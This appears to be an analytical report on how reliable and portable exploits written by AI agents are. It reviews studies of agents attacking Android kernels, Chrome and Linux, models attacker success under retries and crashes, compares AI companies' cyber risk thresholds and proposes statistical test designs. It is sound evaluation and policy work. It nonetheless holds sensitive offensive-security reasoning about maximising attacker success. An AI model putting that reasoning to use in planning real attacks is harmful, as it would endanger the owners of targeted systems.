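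The ranking also depends on what counts as success. GPT-4o-mini got into at least one service in every run, but into all three in only 56 of them. It was therefore perfectly consistent at finding a single way in, but an attacker who needs access to all three would prefer Gemini.

Few of the failures involved an exploit that didn't work. Qwen usually stopped after breaking into one or two services, as if it had finished. GPT-4o-mini kept exploring until it ran out of steps, and it followed 98 different sequences of stages in its 100 runs. Better instructions or a higher step limit might have raised both models' scores a good deal without making either better at writing exploits.

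These results have other limits besides the age of the models and the ease of the break-ins. For the web shop, Erdem counted a success as soon as a standard tool reported the flaw. The test software also pushed the models to move on when they got stuck, and it ran Claude at a setting that makes output more varied.

Erdem's models also attacked the server directly, without first writing a reusable exploit. An attack like this is only as reliable as the agent, and every failed attempt happens on the victim's machine. Shehada and Qian's agent failed on 21 of the 38 bugs, three of which already had published exploits, but an attacker could rerun it on those bugs in private.

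## Does reliability take most of the work of exploit development?

As far as anyone has measured, reliability usually doesn't take most of the work of exploit development, though it probably does for a few kinds of bug. The best cost figures come from Shehada and Qian's Android study, where making weak exploits more reliable cost about a tenth as much as writing all the exploits, and porting each exploit to two more kernels cost about two thirds as much. But failed attempts cost more than the rest of the project, and many got stuck on problems that a developer could fairly call reliability problems.

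### What counts as the first success?

The usual claim is that getting an exploit to work once takes less work than getting it to work nearly every time, on many versions. This combines reliability with portability, but an exploit may be easy to make reliable and hard to port. The claim also depends on what "working once" means. A developer who counts a success on a machine with debugging tools attached may still have a lot of work left, while one who counts only a success on a fresh machine with no help has already done some of the reliability work.

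Nobody seems to have published a record of developers' hours that separates these stages, so people reason from the gap between a rough exploit and a finished one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $4,000 on an experiment that produced two crude Firefox exploits, or about $2,000 each. The paper rightly warns that this isn't the price of a production exploit. But Anthropic had also removed some of the browser's security features for the test, so part of the gap is the cost of defeating those features, not of making an exploit reliable. The paper estimates neither cost.

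### EternalBlue's missing timeline

EternalBlue looks like a good example of the claim. Three former NSA operators told the New York Times that analysts spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the code to attack it (2019, republished by the NZ Herald). The exploit was nicknamed EternalBluescreen because of its early crashes, but it later became a dependable tool for gathering intelligence.

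So the NSA had a working exploit before it had a reliable one, and it thought the improvement was worth the effort. The story doesn't show how much work the improvement took. The year includes the search for the flaw, which might have taken one month or eleven. The agency might have fixed the crashes within that year or later, during the more than five years it kept the exploit secret. The account also comes from anonymous sources speaking years later.

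### RAND's 22 days

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the US research organisation RAND, used much better data, taken from the records of a group that develops exploits for private use. For 159 exploits, the records include the dates when the group found the vulnerability and when it had a "fully functioning" exploit. The median gap was 22 days. The group finished 71% within a month, and only 10% took more than 90 days.

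If a fully functioning exploit is also a reliable one, reliability work took at most about three weeks in the typical case. The records have no date for the first success, so this work could have taken one of the 22 days or twenty of them. Ablon and Bogart don't say what success rate an exploit needed to count as fully functioning, and they list a reliability metric among the questions for future research.

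Dates for each stage might not have shown whether reliability takes most of the work either. In the process they describe, a developer first learns to trigger the crash dependably, then builds the exploit, and eventually adds support for other platforms and versions. Some of the reliability work comes before any exploit exists, while porting and testing belong to the same stage as writing the exploit.

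The best support for the claim that reliability takes most of the work comes from the two slowest exploits, which took 2 and 2.5 years. Both attacked Windows over a network through a heap overflow (a bug that writes past the end of a block of heap memory), and Ablon and Bogart attribute both delays to reliability problems. One repeatedly worked in the lab but failed in the field. Ablon and Bogart note that real targets may be busier than a test machine or run in another language.

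But two exploits out of 159 are weak evidence about the usual case. Calendar time can also overstate the work involved, because a developer who gets stuck may put an exploit aside for months. Other exploits took a long time because they needed several vulnerabilities at once, or because a customer wanted them to work on several versions.

The 22-day median is also biased in the other direction, because it covers only exploits that the group finished. If a developer gave up on an exploit because it never became reliable enough, the median leaves out those weeks of work.

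The data better support the claim when the work includes keeping an exploit portable over its lifetime. Many developers recheck their exploits whenever the target software changes, and Ablon and Bogart say this "can be an exponential problem over time". They estimate that an exploit and its vulnerability stay unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. Over that period, a little more than three days of upkeep a year would add up to more than the 22 days it typically took to finish the exploit. Nobody recorded how many days of upkeep these exploits needed, so this is only a reason to think the claim may hold for exploits kept in use for years.

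### Calif's Chrome attack

More recent accounts describe people who worked with AI. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* gives an unusually clear timeline for an attack on Chrome that combined five vulnerabilities. Three people worked on it part-time, with help from Gemini, Claude and Codex. They found the first vulnerability in March 2026 and started building the attack in April. They had exploits for Chrome's renderer, the part that handles web pages, within two weeks of finding the bugs in it. By early May, the whole attack worked on Windows, but not often enough to satisfy them. They tuned it on and off for "a couple more weeks" and reached a success rate of about 100% by the first week of June.

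Reliability took between about 15% and half of the project's calendar time, depending on how one counts. The lower figure is two weeks of tuning out of the three months since March. The higher one starts the count in April, when the team began building the attack, and includes all the time from the first full demonstration to the reliable version. Neither figure measures effort, because the team worked part-time throughout and didn't publish its hours. Calif also doesn't say how many runs the "~100%" is based on, and the post names only one build of Windows and one version of V8.

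The AI systems did most of the tuning. The researchers specified how reliable the exploit should be, let Claude and Codex adjust how it arranged the heap, and tested the result. They say they could have done the tuning themselves with enough time, but preferred to work on other things. By their account, the final reliability work took weeks to finish but required very little human attention.

Claude did worse at moving the attack from a stand-alone copy of V8 to Chrome. Part of the exploit relied on a testing command that Chrome doesn't offer, and Claude tried many strategies without finding a replacement. It succeeded at once when a person gave it a hint of a few words. The hard step in this project was closer to adapting the exploit than to making it reliable.

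### STAR Labs' race

STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days*, from July 2026, is an intern's account of attacking the Linux desktop system CentOS 9 for a hacking contest. The bug was a race condition, and at first the exploit took more than 15 minutes to win the race. With AI's help, the intern cut this to about five seconds.

Losing this race usually does no harm, so the exploit can keep trying. If time is limited, winning the race faster also makes the exploit more reliable. The contest allowed three attempts within 30 minutes, so an exploit that needed over 15 minutes might have won the race only once, or not at all. The speed-up could count as reliability work or as part of getting a usable exploit, depending on how those are defined.

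The finished exploit succeeded in all ten test runs on the intern's laptop. Six runs took about ten seconds each, and the other four took between 47 and 111 seconds, probably because the laptop was overheating. The intern could not use it in the contest because three other entrants won all the prizes first.

The intern gained some of the exploit's reliability by giving up portability. An early version used a general technique that needed adjusting for each machine. The intern replaced it with a simpler, more dependable technique that works only because of how the target kernel's code happened to be compiled. It relies on fixed positions in that build and doesn't work at all on some later kernels. Making the exploit both reliable and portable would have taken more work.

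STAR Labs says that AI made it much quicker to try out ideas but had "clear blind spots", and that human judgement was still crucial, especially for fine-tuning. This doesn't fit well with Calif's experience of handing the fine-tuning to AI. Each account is a single anecdote, and the two projects involved different bugs and targets.

### What each stage cost in the Android study

Shehada and Qian are the only researchers here who published separate costs for writing exploits, improving them and porting them. These are the prices of the AI model's work and don't include the researchers' time:

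| Stage | Exploits | Total cost | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit that passes once on a fresh virtual phone | 17 | $6,488 | $321 | Limited to $1,250 |
| Reworking exploits that succeeded in fewer than eight of ten runs | 5 | $606 | Not published | $305 |
| Adapting to a newer kernel on the same branch | 17 | $1,097 | $12 | $513 |
| Adapting to a kernel on a neighbouring branch | 17 | $3,106 | $33 | $838 |

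These results count against the part of the claim about reliability, since reworking the five weak exploits cost only 9% as much as writing all 17. The exploit that improved from four successes to ten cost less than $8 to rework, while half of the $606 spent on rework went to the one that stayed at three. The amount spent on reworking an exploit was therefore a poor guide to how much its reliability improved.

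The comparison is an imperfect test of the claim, though, because the $6,488 already includes the reliability work needed to pass on a fresh phone. The agent also didn't have to raise an exploit's success rate from 80% or 90% to 99%. That step might have been the most expensive, and the study has no figures for it.

Adapting all the exploits to both new kernels cost $4,203, much more than the rework. Together, the two cost $4,809, or about 43% of everything spent on the successful exploits. Getting each exploit to work the first time still cost more, but that would have changed if the exploits had been adapted to a third kernel for as much as it cost to adapt them to the neighbouring branch.

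The medians suggest a different answer from the totals, because a typical exploit cost $321 to write and $33 to move to a neighbouring kernel. About ten moves would cost as much as writing it. The totals are much higher because of a few expensive cases. Six of the 17 exploits account for 91% of the spending on neighbouring branches, and one exploit accounts for almost half of the spending on newer kernels. Porting a single exploit will probably cost little, but a budget for porting all of them should allow for the expensive ones.

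Even these individual costs are partly luck. For the exploit whose two target kernels were identical, the agent spent $12 on the first move and $33 on the second. (By coincidence, these are also the two medians. Without this exploit the medians would be $11 and $34, so it doesn't distort the comparison.)

### The runs that failed

All of these figures exclude the 21 bugs for which the agent never produced a verified exploit. Runs on those bugs cost $20,692, more than three times as much as the 17 successes. When Shehada and Qian include these runs and the cost of selecting the bugs, the cost of a verified exploit rises from a median of $321 to an average of $1,692.

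In five of the 21 runs, the agent decided that it couldn't exploit the bug. The other 16 reached the spending limit. These include the two runs whose exploits worked only on the agent's own phone; the remaining 14 didn't get that far. Shehada and Qian report that in most of the runs that hit the limit, the agent built important parts of an exploit, then used up its budget trying to make the exploit work without its development aids, such as a debugging tool that holds the kernel still at a critical moment or one that reveals memory addresses an ordinary app can't see.

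One of these bugs was a race condition for which a published exploit already existed. When a debugging tool paused part of the kernel, the agent's attack could switch off one of Android's main defences. Without the pause, the attack either missed the brief window when it could work or crashed the phone. An attacker can't pause a victim's kernel, so by a strict definition the agent never had a first success. But the remaining problem was to hit that window often enough, and most developers would call that reliability work.

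The answer for the whole study depends on where such runs belong. Leaving adaptation aside, the agent's work on the 38 bugs cost about $27,800, including the rework. The table shows how the share changes if all the money spent on a failed run counts as reliability work:

| What counts as reliability work | Cost | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Reworking verified exploits | $606 | 2% |
| The above, plus the two runs that had a local success | About $3,100 | 11% |
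| The above, plus the 14 runs that hit the limit earlier | About $20,600 | 74% |

The agent spent some of the money counted in the 74% on triggering the bugs and building the first parts of each attack, so that figure is certainly too high for the runs it covers. The 2% is certainly too low, because the agent must have done some stabilising before its successful exploits first passed. Narrowing the range would require sorting the spending by task using the session logs.

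### Which bugs fit the claim

The claim that reliability takes most of the work is most believable for narrow races and for memory corruption where the attacker can't control what else the target is doing. One example is the race exploit that stayed at three successes out of ten. After it first passed, the agent spent another $1,229 on improving it and moving it to two other kernels. Writing it probably cost less than that, and can't have cost much more because of the $1,250 limit. RAND's two slowest exploits also attacked memory remotely, on machines the developers didn't control.

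For bugs that depend less on timing and memory layout, most of the work is getting the exploit to succeed once. The agent's exploit for a Linux bug called Dirty Frag succeeded in all ten runs without any rework. Moving it to two other kernels cost $3.51 in total, and the exploit code didn't change.

But a reliable exploit can still be hard to move to another kernel. Another exploit also succeeded in all ten runs, but the agent spent $838 moving it to a neighbouring kernel branch, the most expensive move in the study. The older kernel lacked part of the scheduler, the code that decides which program runs next, so the agent had to redesign a large part of the attack.

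AI has clearly reduced the human effort that reliability work takes. An agent can adjust and rerun an exploit all night, and Calif's researchers were glad to hand over a job they found tedious. It is much less clear whether AI has reduced reliability's share of the total work. Calif estimates that a top security firm would once have needed six months to a year of nearly full-time work for an attack like the one on Chrome, but doesn't divide that estimate into stages. If AI speeds up finding bugs and writing the first exploit as much as it speeds up reliability work, the share stays the same.

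## When does an unreliable exploit still pose a serious threat?

An unreliable exploit is a serious threat if the attacker can tolerate failed attempts, as criminals who will take any victim they can get usually can. A spy who wants to get into one particular computer often can't tolerate them.

People who find low reliability reassuring tend to be thinking of espionage, where a valuable target may allow only one attempt and a crash can alert the defenders and lead them to the flaw. Microsoft reasoned similarly in 2008, when it said that a flaw was less attractive to attackers if they couldn't exploit it consistently.

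Some people aren't reassured by low success rates because software attacks are cheap to repeat. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, argues that a 1% success rate is little evidence of weakness if each attempt costs a dollar and the attacker needs only one success. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI has made a similar point that models able to work longer on their own make brute-force attacks, which rely on repeated attempts, more feasible.

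Each side is right about the attackers it has in mind. Which argument applies depends on how the exploit fails and what the attacker loses when it does.

### What retries can and can't do

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, fails safely with probability f and fails fatally with probability c, so that the three add up to 1. After a safe failure, the attacker is back where they started. If they can keep trying for as long as they like, their overall chance of success P is therefore

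P = s + fP

which works out to

P = s / (s + c)

Safe failures cost the attacker time but don't change the final result.

Two exploits that each succeed in 30% of attempts can pose different threats if the attacker can retry after a harmless failure but not after a crash. If one crashes the target in 10% of attempts and fails harmlessly in the other 60%, it eventually succeeds with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If the other crashes the target every time it fails, its chance of success stays at 30%. A test that reported only the success rate per attempt would give both the same score.

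The kind of failure can matter more than the success rate. Suppose a crash ends the attack but any other failure allows another attempt. An exploit that works in only 5% of attempts and crashes the target in 0.5% will eventually succeed 91% of the time, while one that works in 80% of attempts and crashes the target in the rest will never get above 80%. The 5% exploit takes an average of 18 attempts to reach a success or a crash, and with a limit of five attempts, its chance of success is only 22%.

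Not all published success rates account for retries. Zeng and colleagues' rates do correspond to s/(s + c), the attacker's chance of success with retries, because all their failed runs ended in a crash. Some of Shehada and Qian's failures may have left the phone running, which would let an attacker try again. For their exploit that succeeded in three runs out of ten, an attacker's chance would be about 30% if all seven failures were crashes, and close to 100% if none were.

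The formula assumes that every attempt has the same odds, whatever happened before. This is wrong when the failures have a common cause. Suppose an exploit always works on 30% of machines and always fails safely on the others, because they run a different build. Its average success rate is 30% and it never causes a crash, so the formula gives certain success. But an attacker who fails once on a machine will fail there every time. They could still break into 30% of a large group of machines, but they would have to adapt the exploit to get into the rest.

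A failed attempt may also leave the target's memory in a state that blocks the next attempt, or it may alert the defenders. If a quarter of the gentle exploit's safe failures lead defenders to block the attack, that quarter counts as fatal. This raises c from 0.1 to 0.25 and lowers the attacker's chance of success from 75% to 55%.

Whether a crash is fatal depends on the target too. Crashes hardly slowed the Blaster worm, because its victims restarted by themselves.

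When an AI agent attacks a live network directly, a failed attempt can get it locked out. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Against a real network, that result could mean anything from a 30% chance of success to near certainty, depending on whether the attacker could keep trying after a failure.

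### Expected cost per success

Irregular proposes that testers report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. It is the total cost of all runs, including the failures, divided by the number of successful runs. Irregular gives two examples from its tests of a leading model:

| Task | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
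| Moving through a network and exploiting a recently published flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The network task has the higher success rate but costs over four times as much per success. Irregular says that when a small chance of success translates into a manageable cost, the task "should be treated as practically solved".

These are averages, so an attacker who spends $224 on the encryption task still has a 36% chance of no successes, and would have to budget about $670 for a 95% chance of at least one. The estimates may also be rough, because Irregular doesn't give the number of runs. One success in 24 runs would produce the 4.16% rate. If that is where it came from, the true cost per success could plausibly be anywhere between about $190 and $38,000.

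If a model has never solved a task, Irregular treats the task as a likely limit of the model's ability. It rightly adds that testers should say how much they spent before giving up. But even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%. At that rate and $3.81 a run, each success would cost about $130 on average, which is less than the cost of the encryption task that the model did solve.

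The runs in these figures are attempts by an agent, not repeated runs of a finished exploit. If the agent attacks a victim directly, a 4.16% success rate means about 23 failures for every success, and the victim might notice any of them. The dollar cost is the same whether the agent fails against a victim or in private.

Irregular recommends using cost as the measure for attackers with limited resources who target many systems, can retry, and face few consequences if someone notices. It advises against relying on cost when a skilled group, often working for a state, is attacking one specific live system. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, prompt them to strengthen the system, or permanently close off that way in. More money doesn't help an attacker who has lost their only way in, so such a group needs a high chance of success within a few attempts.

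Irregular lists other limits. Prices for AI models change, so a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Test environments also often lack the monitoring and active defences of real systems, and those protections could make each success more expensive.

### Four kinds of attack

The two exploits that each succeed in 30% of attempts do equally well in some situations and very differently in others:

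| Situation | Gentle exploit (10% crashes) | Crash-prone exploit (70% crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | 30% |
| Up to three attempts, but a crash ends the attack | 59% | 30% |
| Unlimited attempts, but a crash ends the attack | 75% | 30% |
| Up to three attempts, and the target recovers from crashes | 66% | 66% |
| One attempt on a system where a crash is itself harmful: chance of harm | 40% | 100% |

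An unreliable exploit is still a serious threat in mass exploitation, where an attacker tries thousands of machines and doesn't need any particular one. Suppose an exploit costs $2,000 to develop and almost nothing to run, and the attacker tries it once on each of 10,000 vulnerable machines. If it works 10% of the time, they break into 1,000 machines at $2 each. If it works 90% of the time, they break into 9,000 at about 22 cents each. Both costs are so low that the difference would hardly affect the attacker's decision, so low reliability reduces the damage without making the attack impractical.

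Crashes can further reduce the threat from an unreliable exploit by revealing the attack, though an attacker using an N-day vulnerability loses less if discovered, because the fix is already out.

In local privilege escalation, an attacker who can already run programs on a machine as an ordinary user tries to gain full control of it. A kernel crash restarts the machine, but if the attacker's access survives the restart, they can try again. The crash-prone exploit then has a 66% chance of succeeding within three attempts. It is more dangerous on a home computer, whose owner may dismiss two unexplained restarts as bad luck, than at a company that monitors its servers and would probably investigate.

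If an attacker gets only one attempt at a high-value target, the threat depends on how often a single attempt succeeds, and that rate falls quickly when an attack has several stages. If an attack has to take over a browser, escape its sandbox and then take over the kernel, and each stage works 90% of the time, the whole attack works only 73% of the time.

An exploit's low reliability protects such a target, but an agent's low consistency mostly doesn't, because an attacker who knows the target's configuration can rerun the agent in private and test the exploit on a copy of the target.

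A single target organisation may also offer several ways in. If an attacker needs to get into only one of ten employees' phones, an exploit that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody notices the failures. If the first crash puts the whole organisation on alert, the chance drops to about 75% for an exploit that usually fails without a crash, and to 30% for one that crashes whenever it fails.

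**Industrial systems.** If a computer that controls pumps or a production line stops, that alone may cause damage. An attacker who only wants disruption succeeds by crashing it, so the crash-prone exploit causes harm on every attempt and the gentle one on only 40%. Even a proof of concept that can only crash its target might be enough. However, an attacker who wants to cause specific physical damage usually needs control of the system, and many plants have separate safety equipment that shuts the process down if a controller fails. In those plants, a crash may halt production for a day without hurting anyone.

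### Do AI companies' risk thresholds mention reliability?

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor Google gives a minimum success rate for exploits in its cyber thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The definition of "Critical", the level Astra reached, refers to "functional zero-day exploits" (exploits for flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about).

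The High level is mainly about the volume of attacks, so expected cost per success would be a natural measure. The Critical level is about well-defended systems, where a failed attempt is more likely to have consequences. An exploit that works one time in ten could still count as "functional", though OpenAI doesn't say whether it would. Counting it may be right for some of the targets the company has in mind. OpenAI's examples of possible harm include the hacking of "military or industrial systems", and an unreliable exploit could do a lot of damage to an industrial system.

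OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union, comes closer to mentioning reliability. Its examples for the middle of three cyber tiers include a model that "demonstrates consistency in operations to scale damage or avoid discovery". Scaling damage and avoiding discovery are both good reasons for an attacker to want a reliable exploit. But OpenAI doesn't say how consistent the model must be, or whether it means the consistency of the agent or the reliability of its exploits. The phrase appears only in the examples, and the top tier has nothing like it.

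Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is to succeed, so reliability should count in principle, but Google doesn't explain how to include it. There is no simple rule, because halving an exploit's success rate halves the expected harm if the attacker has one attempt, but may barely reduce it if they can retry safely.

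Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers those in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

No single minimum success rate for treating an exploit as a serious threat would suit every attacker. An exploit that works 30% of the time can give an attacker a 30% or 75% chance of breaking in, or make damage certain, depending on how it fails and what it attacks. Instead of setting a minimum, a company could state which attacker it is worried about and how many attempts that attacker would get.

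The tests behind these decisions already build in assumptions about the number of attempts. OpenAI tests its models on 15 simulated networks, and according to Epoch AI, a model passes a network if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would pass 56% of the time. This is a sensible way to score the threat from attackers who can keep trying, but it reveals little about the threat from attackers with few attempts.

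Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for both kinds of attacker. The model succeeded at least once on nine of ten long attack scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%. Irregular also found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's own experts had more success with Astra. The company reports that the model broke out of a hardened browser and, in a separate attack, went from ordinary user access to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI cites both attacks as evidence that Astra meets the Critical threshold, but doesn't report in its announcement how often either one worked.

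## How could reliability and portability be measured?

A full test would run a finished exploit many times on newly started machines that its author can't see, then repeat the runs on other versions of the software. Google's kernelCTF program and several research teams already do parts of this, but none does all of it.

### Running the finished exploit

The exploit's author, whether a person or an AI agent, submits one file with any settings it needs and can't change the submission afterwards. This is easy to enforce with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Google already asks kernelCTF entrants who attack an unfixed flaw to submit a hash before they reveal the exploit. Shehada and Qian stored a hash with every Android exploit that passed their test.

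If an agent can keep changing its exploit during a test, the result may reflect its luckiest version. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could turn known Linux and Windows kernel flaws into building blocks for an exploit, such as the ability to write a chosen value to a chosen address. An agent could submit many programs, and one success settled the task even if later submissions failed. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can do the task at all, but it doesn't show how often any one of its programs works.

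The tester also has to measure each exploit separately, even when one agent wrote several for the same flaw. When an agent in *MobileCybench* succeeded in both attempts at a task, it found the same weakness both times in 42 of the 44 cases where the researchers could tell, but the exploits varied much more.

Every run needs a full restart and a new secret to steal. Restoring a snapshot of a running machine is faster, but each restored copy has the same random addresses and memory layout, so the tester may learn little more from ten runs of one snapshot than from a single run.

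The tester should also try the exploit on a version of the software where the flaw has been fixed. If the exploit still works, it must be using a different flaw or a mistake in the test. Lee and Brumley use fixed builds of V8 to check that a crash comes from the intended bug. The grading software needs testing too. Jang and colleagues ran their Linux grader 324 times on 108 cases, including attempts to fool it, and it gave the right answer every time.

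For each run, the tester records the time taken and whether the result was a success, a safe failure or a fatal failure. Thirty runs might produce 21 successes, six safe failures and three crashes. Reporting only the 70% success rate wouldn't distinguish the safe failures from the crashes. To check whether failures were safe, the tester can rerun the exploit after each one without restarting the machine. If these reruns succeed less often than runs on a fresh machine, the failed runs did some damage.

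*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a measure of consistency that requires a system to succeed in every repeated trial, leave things in the correct state and cause no side effects. An exploit can take control of a kernel but leave it so damaged that it crashes a minute later. Four of Shehada and Qian's 17 exploits took steps to prevent this. The tester should therefore also watch the target for a fixed time after each success and record any crash.

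The next step is to repeat the runs on busy machines. Load affects some exploits far more than others, so the tester should publish the idle and busy rates separately. It would also help to run ordinary programs on some machines for a few hours before the attack, since a newly started machine has unusually tidy memory.

### Moving to other versions

A tester can measure portability by running the same exploit file on a grid of targets. Three software versions, two common configurations and two levels of load would make 12 combinations. Every version must contain the flaw, and the set should include the most widely installed versions and some from before and after a change that is likely to matter, such as a reorganisation of the kernel's memory pools.

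Some versions should be held out, so that the author doesn't have them while writing the exploit. If an exploit works in 95% of runs on the versions its author had but in 40% on the held-out ones, it probably depends on details that the author looked up. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's exact version should then expect a success rate closer to 40%.

A separate test measures whether the agent can adapt an exploit to a new version of the target. The agent gets a fixed budget, and the tester records whether it succeeds, how many submissions it makes, how much it spends and how much human help it gets. The cost should include failed attempts, as in Irregular's expected cost per success. Each adapted exploit then goes through the same repeated runs as the original.

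The result depends heavily on what counts as an adaptation. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues required the new attack to use the same flaw and have the same kind of effect, so an agent got no credit for only crashing a server if the original attack ran code on it. Agents could rewrite the attack and rebuild the environment around it, but could not edit the vulnerable software. An older tool that could change only the attack's input succeeded on 11 of the 127 releases, while the best agent, which could also change the attack's code, succeeded on 74.

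Existing tests cover much of this:

| Part of the measurement | Who does it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one submitted exploit | Google, for the kernelCTF bonus | A published number of runs; other versions |
| Fresh targets that the author can't see | Shehada and Qian, with ten runs per exploit | Busy machines |
| Idle and busy machines | Zeng and colleagues, with 5,000 runs per exploit | Other kernel versions |
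| Unchanged exploits on other versions | Jiang and colleagues; Nguyen-Huu and colleagues | A success rate for each version |
| Adaptation and its cost | Shehada and Qian | Repeated runs of the adapted exploits |

### How many runs are enough?

If an exploit succeeds in nine of ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its true reliability runs from about 60% to 98%. The interval is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed success rate p in n runs, its two ends are

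[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 71% to 109%, which is impossible. After ten successes in ten runs, the simpler formula gives an interval with no width at all, as if the exploit could never fail.

More runs narrow the range, but slowly:

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
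| 27 of 30 | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of reliability. If the pass mark is nine, an exploit that works 80% of the time has about a 38% chance of passing, as in the kernelCTF example, and one that works 90% of the time has about a 26% chance of failing.

To show that an exploit works more than 90% of the time, a tester can ask how often a 90% exploit would get the same result by luck. It gets through n runs without a failure with probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 runs and 4.7% for 29, so 29 runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence. Higher standards take many more:

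| To show reliability above | Runs needed, with no failures | Chance that a 99% exploit manages this |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 87% |
| 90% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% |

The last column shows the drawback of allowing no failures. An exploit that works 95% of the time should pass a test for "more than 90%", but it has only a 23% chance of succeeding in all 29 runs. The tester can allow one failure in 46 runs or two in 61 and keep the same confidence, but must choose which test to use before starting. Otherwise, a tester who starts again after every failure will eventually see 29 successes in a row from almost any exploit.

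Comparing two exploits takes even more data. A tester needs about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between reliabilities of 80% and 90%.

### Why extra runs can't replace extra exploits

Running one exploit a thousand times can measure that exploit's reliability precisely, but it gives little information about how reliable the model's exploits are in general. The model's next exploit, for a different bug, might work half as often.

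Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for this problem. They apply it to tasks and repeated attempts, but it works equally well for exploits and repeated runs. If a model has written M exploits and the tester runs each one N times, the variance of the average success rate is

τ²/M + w/(MN)

Here τ² is the variance in true reliability across exploits, and w is the average variance of a single run. More runs per exploit shrink only the second term. If the exploits differ a lot, the first term soon dominates, and only testing more exploits reduces it.

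Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

The same mistake would be easy to make with Shehada and Qian's results, where 84% of 170 runs succeeded. Treating all 170 runs as independent evidence about the agent gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 90% for the average reliability of its exploits. Treating the 17 exploits as the independent units instead gives roughly 72% to 96%. Even a million runs of each exploit would narrow this only to about 73% to 95%. Testing 34 exploits ten times each would narrow it more, to about 76% to 93%, if the new exploits varied as much as the old ones.

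Similar software versions create the same problem. Two neighbouring kernel builds may differ only in a few lines that the exploit never touches, so success on one almost guarantees success on the other. If the results on 20 builds have a correlation of 0.8, they provide about as much information as results on 1.2 unrelated builds. A success rate of "19 of 20 versions" is therefore much weaker evidence of portability if all 20 were released within the same two months.

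One solution is to keep related results together when calculating the uncertainty. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. To estimate the uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times, each time drawing whole families at random. A test of exploit writing could draw whole bugs instead, each with all of its exploits, versions and runs.

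Jang and colleagues report 990 results from 11 combinations of agent and model, but point out that these cover only 45 different tasks.

### One success in k, or success in all k?

Testers who repeat an attempt k times can count how often at least one attempt succeeds, usually written pass@k, or how often all of them do, written pass^k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the formulas are

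pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If each of three independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 87.5%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 12.5%. *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes the two measures as upper and lower bounds on a model's performance.

Pass@k fits an attacker who can try k times and needs to get in once, provided that a failure doesn't end the attack. It also fits a company that wants to know whether a model can do something at all. Pass^k is the better measure for someone who needs every attempt to succeed, such as a spy who has one chance at each of three computers and will lose all three if any attempt fails.

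An agent's reported success rate can change a good deal depending on whether it counts flaws reproduced at least once or only those reproduced every time. For *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), researchers had an AI agent try to reproduce 100 known Linux kernel flaws, then repeated the whole test. The agent reproduced 56 flaws the first time and 52 the second. It reproduced 63 at least once and 45 both times. A reader who saw only the 63 might not guess that the agent failed on nearly half the flaws in each round.

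An agent's average success rate isn't enough to work out how many tasks it will solve at least once over several runs. Jang and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.4 through their tasks five more times, giving it a crash program for each flaw. On Linux, it solved 41% of the tasks in an average run and 84% at least once. On Windows, it solved 24% in an average run and 35% at least once. Extra attempts helped much more on Linux, where the agent's failures apparently depended more on luck.

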